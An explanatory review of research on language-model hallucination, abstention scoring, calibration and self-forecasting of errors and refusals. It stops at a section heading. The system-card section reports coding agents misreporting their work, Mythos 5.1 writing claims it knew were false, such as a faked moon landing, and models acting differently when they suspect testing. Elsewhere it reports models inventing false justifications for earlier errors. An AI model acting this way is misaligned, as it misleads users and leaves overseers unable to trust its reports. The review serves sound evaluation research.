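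A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and saying that one isn't certain counts as an abstention. The test then reports three figures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

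hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not fully correct

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The net score subtracts 1 for each wrong answer. In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth with a score of 0. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate (the share of the remaining questions it answered wrongly instead of abstaining) was 81%. It therefore got 0.81 × 61% = 49% of all questions wrong, for a net score of about −10.

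In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it just because the easy questions are gone, so it isn't fair to compare scores across versions.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026, at 68%. Its net score was 46, which is its accuracy minus the 22% of answers that were wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of responses that were not fully correct, so it was 22/32, or about 69%. This means that when Fable 5.1 didn't have the full answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining.

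Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not in the top three, so it was at most Fable 5.1's 46, which means Argon got at most about 48% of questions right. At that accuracy, it would get 4% of the remaining 52% wrong, or about 2% of all questions.

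The best model therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The table shows the same answers scored with different penalties for errors, assuming that Argon's accuracy is at its limit.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 44 | 14 |
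| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable 5.1 is best for someone who will check every answer anyway. Otherwise, the Gemini models are better. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if its instructions stated a harsher penalty, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

The hallucination rate is misleading on its own. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the old version of the test, at 1%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to another 5% of the questions, all ones it had previously abstained on, it would make the same number of errors, but its rate would rise from 22/32 (69%) to 22/27 (81%).

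Anthropic's models became more likely to attempt an answer during 2026. Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. On the old version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score didn't change.

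These figures don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on the old version, one point above Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis also counts the test toward its overall ranking of models, with accuracy weighted at 10% and a low hallucination rate at 5%. Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream tests to give makers an incentive to train models to abstain, and this ranking partly does so.

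### Honesty tests in system cards

Models can fabricate more than quiz answers. A coding agent, for example, may report that it ran tests when it didn't. Developers publish some results on such behavior in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks released with new models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safety restrictions, describes a simulated audit. Two investigator models each put Mythos 5.1 through about 2,100 scenarios. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous Claude models, and it was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The results are scores on a scale that goes up to 10, so they don't show how often an agent misreports its work.

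The June 2026 card for Fable 5 does include a rate for dishonest summaries of coding work, which Digital Applied (2026) reports as 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test presumably used situations that encourage misreporting, because programmers would hardly have tolerated an agent that misled them about two thirds of its ordinary work. If so, the drop is good evidence of improvement, but 4.6% isn't an estimate of how often Fable 5 misleads its users.

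Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models on another test, MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure from a user or a developer's instructions. It was more willing to write, for instance, that the moon landing was faked. In its written reasoning, it identified the claim as false but treated the request as low in harm. Training a model to abstain when it lacks knowledge wouldn't prevent this, because the model had the right answer.

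Good results in a system card may not carry over to ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. A model that reports its work honestly when it seems to be in a test might do so less reliably elsewhere.

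Calibration on short facts may not carry over to open-ended work either. In tests with biologists, Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable of supporting literature reviews but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", according to a system card excerpt quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model tended to overestimate the originality of small variations on existing work.

### What abstention costs

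Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that training models to abstain can't prevent errors without also making them withhold right answers. In their view, models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. They suspect that models can't fully separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

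The paper illustrates the trade-off with a simulated model that is well calibrated, gets 25% of questions wrong, and has an AUROC of 0.71. On 1,000 questions, it would give 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. To cut the errors to 5% of all questions, it must withhold 200 of the wrong answers, and it would also have to withhold about 390 of the right ones, or 52%.

Better discrimination between right and wrong answers reduces the number of right answers the model withholds, but slowly. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95. The studies that Yona and colleagues review mostly report values between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Yona and colleagues also point out that "confession" training, which taught models to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, did not get them to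 admit hallucinations.

Results from Google, where two of the three authors work, suggest that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so it got 40% of questions wrong. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, so it got 22% wrong, a reduction of nearly half.

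The simulated model, with an AUROC of 0.71, would have lost far more, about ten points for the same reduction in errors. This estimate assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, which comes close to reproducing the paper's own figures. Greater factual knowledge in the newer Gemini may have hidden some of the loss, but the gain in knowledge would have had to be very large to hide all of it.

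Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy of 59% is even harder to reconcile with the 52% figure. If declining had removed 52% of its correct answers, its accuracy without declining would have been 59/0.48 = 123%, which is impossible. Even a 28% loss would imply an accuracy of 82% without declining, far above the highest that any model achieved on the test.

The scores don't show how Google did this. A developer could tune a model to the test, since the scoring formula and some of the questions are public. But models score almost the same on the public and private questions, so memorized answers probably don't explain the result. A better explanation may be that the AUROC values in the paper come partly from much older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

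Yona and colleagues are still right that abstention sacrifices some correct answers, and the loss per error avoided seems to be greatest for the last few errors. Argon, whose accuracy was at most 48%, gave at least 11 percentage points fewer right answers than Carbon and at most about 3 points fewer wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in factual knowledge, but it suggests that a developer can remove most wrong answers while losing few right ones, and that removing nearly all of them means losing many more.

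### Expressing doubt instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that models express their uncertainty instead of either answering flatly or declining to answer. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer that the model marks as doubtful would not count. The doubt expressed must match the model's "intrinsic uncertainty", which is how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

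Suppose a model names Petoskey as Claude Shannon's birthplace in six attempts out of ten and Gaylord in the other four. It should say something like "I think it was Petoskey, but I'm not sure". If the model is well calibrated, abstaining on a hundred questions it answers with 60% confidence would prevent 40 errors but lose 60 right answers. Expressing doubt keeps all 60, and the 40 errors come with a warning. The wording has to vary with the model's confidence to be informative.

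The proposal also applies to assistants that can search. A model that can usefully estimate its own uncertainty could look up only the facts it is unsure of, and could double-check a search result that conflicts with something it reliably recalls correctly. Without this ability, it may search unnecessarily or rely on incorrect recall.

Yona and colleagues think matching a model's wording to its internal state is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the wording doesn't also have to match the world. They admit the training is difficult. A fixed set of examples labeled "I don't know" goes out of date as the model learns, and can then teach it to express doubt about facts it has stored. Rewards that depend on the model's current answers, like those in *TIAR*, may help. A model might also learn a superficial habit, such as sounding doubtful whenever a question contains a rare name.

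A model can also be consistently wrong, which is a more basic problem. If it answers "Gaylord" ten times out of ten, its intrinsic uncertainty is close to zero, and under the proposal it would state the error with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can fix. The reward that Damani and colleagues use would instead push the model's stated confidence down toward 80% if its unanimous answers are right only 80% of the time. That number is more useful to readers, who want to know whether an answer is true, not whether the model would repeat it. It is also harder to learn, as the large calibration errors on unfamiliar questions show.

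Other researchers argue that models contain information about which statements are true, and that better methods could extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact. The Gemini results don't settle this, but they show that it is too early to treat models' current ability to discriminate between true and false statements as a limit.

Users may also prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can mark only the doubtful date or line of code. That would be less annoying, but it might not lead users to check more, since participants clicked less when Li and Aral highlighted doubtful text.

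Expressing doubt is also of little use for many fabrications. "Probably Petoskey" gives the reader a good candidate to check. But suppose a lawyer asks for a precedent and the model would invent a different case name on every attempt. Each name is almost certainly false, and adding "I'm not sure" only sends the lawyer to look for a case that doesn't exist. The model should say it doesn't know of a precedent.

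## Can a model forecast its own errors?

Several safeguards depend on the model's own estimate of whether it is right. For example, an assistant that searches only when its confidence is low won't look up a false memory in which it has high confidence. Researchers have tested how well models predict whether they will get a question right, judge whether they got it right, and predict how many questions of a certain type they will get right. A self-forecast is a prediction made before answering, about either one question or a whole type, and a self-check is a judgment of a finished answer.

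A model can estimate its chance of error before it answers a question, after it answers, or across a whole type of question, and it can do well at one of these and badly at another. When a user asks where Claude Shannon was born, a model that hasn't answered yet can only judge how likely it is to have learned the birthplace. Once it has wrongly answered "Gaylord", it can also compare that answer with what else it has learned about Shannon. This may expose the mistake, but models also tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Across a whole type of question, a model might correctly predict that it will get 60 of 100 birthplaces right without being able to identify which 60. A developer could use that prediction to decide that birthplace questions need a web search, but the assistant couldn't use it to choose which answers to withhold.

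### Two measures from 2022

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022), which introduced two measures and tested them on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is true. After answering a question, the model receives the question and its answer with two options, "True" and "False", and the probability it gives to "True" is recorded. This self-check needs no extra training, and it was informative on tasks from trivia to programming. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers overall.

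Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. It became reasonably well calibrated after the researchers showed the model 20 examples from the same task. P(True) therefore carried over to a new task only when someone supplied examples from that task.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. If 20 of the answers were right, the target was 20/30, or 67%.

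The table gives AUROC values for how well P(IK) separated the questions the largest model could answer from those it couldn't, where 0.5 is chance. The four training tasks in the last column are those in the first four rows, so the math word problems were new to the model in both cases.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
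| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone carried over very well to arithmetic and only slightly to story completion. Calibration carried over worse than discrimination. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave uniformly low forecasts, so a product that withheld answers with forecasts below 50% would have withheld nearly all of them, including the right ones. Training on all four tasks fixed this.

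Kadavath and colleagues also found that P(IK) rose when they gave the model a document relevant to the question, although the P(IK) training had used only questions without documents. This is encouraging for assistants that search, because their chance of being right depends on what they find.

### Forecasts before answering

Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models to produce P(IK), but researchers can ask a current assistant for a forecast directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, because a model could otherwise solve the task first and then assess its solution instead of forecasting.

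Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still tell the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't better than chance.

In a second experiment, each model could accept or decline nine programming contracts in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and told it the result of each contract it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

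Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more selective, even though it got no better at telling the tasks it would solve from those it would fail. If a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, accepting 100 contracts and solving 50 earns it nothing, however well its confidence ranks them. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and solves 32 of those, it earns 32 − 18 = $14. An overconfident model can therefore accept too many contracts even when its confidence ranking could help it choose. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and all of them kept predicting success rates above 50% after failing about half the time.

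In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software repairs and gave a new forecast after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, but it also rose slowly on the ones that failed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

Training can improve forecasts considerably. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small open models decide, before attempting each problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. They scored the choices with macro F1, which averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and the ones it can't. On math, a model that could solve 82% of the problems would have scored about 0.45 by always choosing to solve them. Qwen3-4B scored only slightly higher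 before training, at 0.51, but reached 0.80 after reinforcement learning. Its science score rose from 0.42 to 0.64.

After this training, Qwen3-4B's forecasts on math were about as good as a check that generated five answers and compared them, which scored 0.78. A forecast takes less compute because the model doesn't have to solve the problem five times.

Reinforcement learning left Qwen3-4B's ability to solve math problems intact. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the model to copy the correct choices, it kept only 13% of that ability, so the forecasts it had learned to make fit the model as it was before training.

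However, these forecasts used a lenient definition of success. In math, a problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. A model could correctly forecast that it can solve a problem and still answer wrongly four times out of five, so this training alone wouldn't enable an assistant to predict when its next answer will be wrong.

### Checks after answering

A finished answer gives the model something definite to check. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examined cases in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had apparently made some errors only to support an earlier one, which is a good reason to run a self-check in a new conversation. However, the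 percentages don't show how many true claims the models would also have rejected, which matters because a model that rejected every claim would score 100%.

A model's confidence score can be a poor guide to whether its answer is wrong. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports confidence scores for 237 exam questions. GPT-4o got 71 of them wrong, and it gave 67 of those wrong answers a score of 8 or higher, which the study counts as high confidence. Withholding every answer with a lower score would have removed four errors and one right answer. Low scores usually marked errors, but GPT-4o almost never gave them. The three other systems gave high scores to 88–94% of their wrong answers.

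*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2025 or earlier with 36 people. Two of its tests are self-checks on very hard academic questions. In one, the model answers a question and then states, yes or no, whether it knows how to solve it. In the other, it gives its confidence as a percentage. The best models beat the human average overall, but most fell well short of people in "metacognition" and "self-awareness", the two categories that include these tests.

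That comparison is weak evidence about self-checks, because the categories also include other tasks, such as listing which of a problem's stated conditions the answer relied on. The yes-or-no test is also easy to exploit, since a model that gets only 10 of 100 hard questions right can score 90% by always answering "no". The confidence test measures calibration, so a model could do well on it without being able to pick out its wrong answers.

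### Forecasts for a type of task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to estimate their total number of correct answers. In one of the five studies, participants guessed what hand-drawn sketches were meant to show. After five practice sketches with feedback, they predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right. The table gives the averages for 164 people and for 30 runs of each chatbot.

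| Participant | Predicted | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |

Gemini got fewer than one sketch in 20 right, and its estimate became even less accurate after it tried them all. ChatGPT's forecast was about as good as people's, but its estimate afterwards was much worse. People's estimates improved slightly. The experience of struggling with a sketch may have helped them, and Cash and colleagues suggest that chatbots have no equivalent.

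Unlike some models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 estimated its score more accurately after answering questions than before. On a set of 22 trivia questions, it predicted 14.1 right answers, got 16.2 and afterwards estimated 15.1, so it was underconfident both times.

Another study asked 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether one sports team had higher grades than another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 forecast its total score well, predicting 18.9 right answers and getting 19.3. The total was fairly easy to forecast, since each question had two options and guessing would get about 15 right. But the model's confidence in individual answers had an AUROC of 0.52, so it could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

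A researcher can forecast how well a model will do on a type of task by asking the model directly or by combining its confidence in many individual answers. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) describes both approaches. The second requires sample questions and works only if the individual confidence scores are informative.

To decide where to put safeguards, a developer needs to know which types of task are riskier. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested most directly whether models can predict this about themselves. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, each covering many situations. For example, one evaluation measured ability across academic subjects, and another measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rate in each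 situation.

The forecasts' score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The table gives the results for two ways of asking.

| What the model saw | Ability by subject | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| The exact test questions | +0.43 | +0.24 |

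When models had only a description of a subject, their forecasts were almost worthless. A model asked how well it does in law and in chemistry could barely tell which was its weaker subject. Comparisons worked somewhat better. When the researchers described two subjects and asked which would have the higher rate, the correlation for ability rose to +0.29.

The exact questions helped more, but even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between subjects (0.43² ≈ 0.18). This kind of forecast also has limited practical use, because a developer who already has the exact questions and the correct answers can run the model and count its errors.

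Some models wrongly forecast that they would never fail in a particular way. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give up a correct answer under pressure 0% of the time in every subject. A developer who relied on that forecast would see no need to protect users who dispute a correct answer, even though the assistant might replace it with a wrong one.

### Forecasts of refusals

Models do much better at predicting whether they will refuse a request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, on sensitive subjects such as weapons and fraud, and gave each model three wordings of every request. The model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation.

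| Model | All requests | Requests it usually but not always answered | Requests it usually but not always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The percentages are the share of correct predictions. They drop sharply for requests that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused, where no forecast could be perfect.

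Filtering by confidence helped only some of the models. When Gondil kept only the highest-confidence predictions, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose to 98.3%, and those predictions still covered 85% of requests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by less than one point, to 89.8%, because it had made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence. Llama's accuracy fell.

The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. Counting only full refusals cut GPT-5.2's accuracy to 56.8%.

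Refusals are probably easier to forecast than factual errors because the relevant information is in the request. A model can recognize a request for bomb-making instructions and predict that it will refuse. But a question about an obscure court case doesn't show whether the model has stored the case correctly. Accurate forecasts of refusals are therefore weak evidence that a model can foresee its fabrications.

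### Does stated confidence guide what a model does?

A good confidence estimate helps only if the model acts on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same scoring rule as Kalai and colleagues, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. If the penalty is λ, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

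As the penalty rose to 100, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The table shows scores for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 or more. In the last column, software applied the rule to the model's stated confidence and withheld any answer below the threshold.

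| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Score | Score with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Applying the rule from outside helped every model, so the confidence scores contained some information that the models weren't using. But all ten still scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstains. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was off by an average of 50 percentage points. Much of the problem was therefore bad confidence estimates, which better decisions alone wouldn't have fixed. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their uncertainty but fail to act on it, which overstates how well the models estimated their uncertainty on this test.

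Barkan and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In their contract experiment, the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, and bad forecasts caused the losses. The stakes explain part of the difference. Winning or losing $1 is equivalent to a penalty of 1, and Wang and colleagues also found that decisions mostly fit the rule at penalties of up to 5. An overconfident model that answers everything will easily pass a test with such low penalties. Feedback may explain the rest, since the models in the contract experiment saw their own failures, while those in Wang and colleagues' study only read about a penalty.

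The choice of models matters too. Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested were small or inexpensive versions. The frontier models in the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the penalty rose, although not nearly enough.

A model's stated confidence may also differ from the internal signal that influences its behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence affects whether models abstain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a signal might fit the models' decisions better than the models' stated percentages.

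In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) cites both results and argues that a self-check shouldn't automatically overrule an answer. In Agolli's invented example, an agent considers 1,000 conclusions, 100 of which rest on sound reasoning. The agent uses an internal signal to decide which to keep, and 95 of the 140 it keeps are sound. Its self-check can't use that signal but still classifies 920 of the 1,000 correctly.

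Suppose the agent now deletes every conclusion that its self-check rejects. It loses 101 of the 140 it had kept, and 57 of those 101 were sound. If each sound conclusion adds one point and each unsound one subtracts one, its score falls from 50 to 37. The self-check is right 92% of the time overall but wrong in most of the cases where it overrules the agent. Agolli suggests checking the disputed conclusions further instead of deleting them. No study has shown that a real assistant works this way, but the example shows that a developer should measure a self-check on the answers it would remove.

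### Do newer models forecast better?

Larger models made better forecasts in the 2022 study, but later results are mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident about programming tasks and tended to be better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't, while GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted its refusals better than Sonnet 4 did. These later improvements were all in Anthropic's models, on tasks other than recalling facts.

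*Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2, the largest model in the comparison, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

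In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) made forecasts about themselves that were not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compared 18 models on nine kinds of prediction about their own behavior, including how likely they were to answer a question correctly. Models got credit only for beating a simple rule based on their overall record. For instance, if a change to the prompt alters a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time but gets no credit. The models showed some skill by this standard, but the more capable ones were not consistently better.

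In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple math problem. The researchers then added a short misleading statement to the problem and asked each model whether it would change its answer. Both predicted that it would not, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. This matters for any assistant that reads documents, because a model that can't foresee being misled by one false sentence is unlikely to warn a developer that a bad search result could mislead it.

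Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use at least one function from a list of common ones, but only one of its five solutions did. It had described the standard way to solve the problem rather than the way it usually solved it.

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that some newer models are much better at recognizing which facts they lack. But a model that abstains correctly on individual questions might still be unable to predict, from a description, which subjects it will get wrong most often.

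### Forecasts by type of error

A developer choosing safeguards would ideally ask a model whether it is more likely to invent a citation, get a date wrong or misquote a document. No published study appears to have tested such forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar compared subjects and situations, and the other studies covered only overall success or failure.

The closest thing to such a forecast is a self-check for one type of error, invented references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and Mackey (2023) had models produce book and article references, then questioned them about each one, for instance by asking who wrote it. A model that cites a real work should be able to give consistent details about it. The researchers could identify invented references this way without consulting any outside source. But they questioned the models only about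 references they had already produced, and did not ask them to predict how often they would invent one.

The measurements needed to score a forecast exist for citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted faulty references from several models into four categories. Of these, 58.3% were "probable real", 31% were near misses of real publications, 4.7% were "distant chimeras" that only loosely resembled real work, and 6.0% were outright fabrications. Most of the errors were therefore distortions of something real.

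A researcher could ask each model to predict what share of its faulty references would fall into each type of error, before showing it any references. Most of the models had similar shares, so a forecast that repeated the average would look good for nearly all of them. GPT-5-mini would be a better test, because 37% of its faulty references were distant chimeras, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model. If it predicted an unusually high share of distant chimeras for itself, that would be evidence that its forecast drew on more than a general description of language models.

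## Do accurate forecasts come from self-knowledge?

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of a village schoolteacher who died in 1870. Anyone who has read about hallucinations could predict that the model will get it wrong. If the model makes the same prediction, it may have detected that the birthday is missing from its memory, or it may have reasoned as an outsider would. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack.

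A model may forecast its own fabrications accurately for at least three reasons. Its internal activity may differ depending on whether it has stored a fact, and the forecast may draw on that difference. The question's wording may show that it would be hard for any model. Or the model may repeat what people have written about language models, for example, that they invent citations. Only the first of these is self-knowledge.

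The explanation for accurate forecasts matters to developers. If the wording of a question is enough to predict a fabrication, they can get the forecast from a small program without asking the model. If the model is repeating published descriptions, its forecast will mostly describe older models, because people write about a model after its training has ended.

### How to tell the explanations apart

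Researchers can test whether Llama's forecasts depend on its internal activity or only on a question's wording by asking both Llama and Qwen whether Llama will get the question right. Both models receive the same words, but only Llama's forecast can draw on Llama's internal activity. If Qwen predicts Llama's errors just as well, the wording is enough to explain the forecast. The comparison is most informative for questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, since both models would get a question wrong if it were simply hard.

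To rule out published descriptions as the source of a model's forecasts, researchers can train the model further until it behaves differently. No text describes the altered model, so forecasts that shift to match its new behavior can't come from reading about it.

Comparing forecasts for questions of the same kind separates the influence of a question's wording from that of published descriptions of language models. The claim that language models often invent citations leads to the same forecast for every citation request, so it can't explain how a model correctly forecasts which requests will succeed. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study forecast better from exact questions than from descriptions of a subject, which suggests that general claims about language models helped them little.

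### How much the question gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a program can predict a model's errors from the question alone. They had Llama-3-8B answer thousands of factual questions and recorded which answers were right. They then gave each question to sBERT, a 22.7-million-parameter model that turns text into a list of numbers summarizing its content, and trained a small network to predict from those numbers whether Llama had answered correctly. The prediction used nothing from inside Llama, and sBERT is too small to have stored many facts, so any success must come from the question.

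For comparison, the researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to read information from Llama's internal activity just before the model answered. The table gives AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance. "New subjects" means the test questions covered different subjects from the training questions.

| Question set | Question alone | Probe inside Llama |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
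| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, new subjects and no either/or questions | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the original ParaRel questions, the program with no access to Llama did nearly as well as the probe. Llama got almost everything right in some subjects and almost everything wrong in others, so recognizing the subject was usually enough to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The form of the question also helps, because a guess at an either/or question is right half the time. When Seo and colleagues removed either/or questions from another set, HotpotQA, the probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

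Flawed answer keys give predictors a third shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" counts as wrong even though it is also true. A predictor can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys and so appear to detect hallucinations.

The probe outperformed sBERT in every test, but self-knowledge may not explain the whole difference. sBERT can identify a question as being about geography, but it probably can't distinguish a famous river from an obscure one. A larger outside model could do so without any access to Llama. The gap between the probe's score and sBERT's therefore probably overstates how much of the probe's success depends on information specific to Llama.

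A much simpler measure sometimes beat the probe. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and looked at the probabilities it gave to its most likely first tokens. This measure scored 0.73 against the probe's 0.70 on ParaRel with new subjects, and 0.76 against 0.73 on the restricted Mintaka set. This is probably because the first-token probabilities reflect uncertainty about the fact when the answer is one word, but may reflect uncertainty about how to begin when it is a full sentence. The measure scored only 0.62 on Explain with new subjects.

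### Does a model predict its errors better than another model does?

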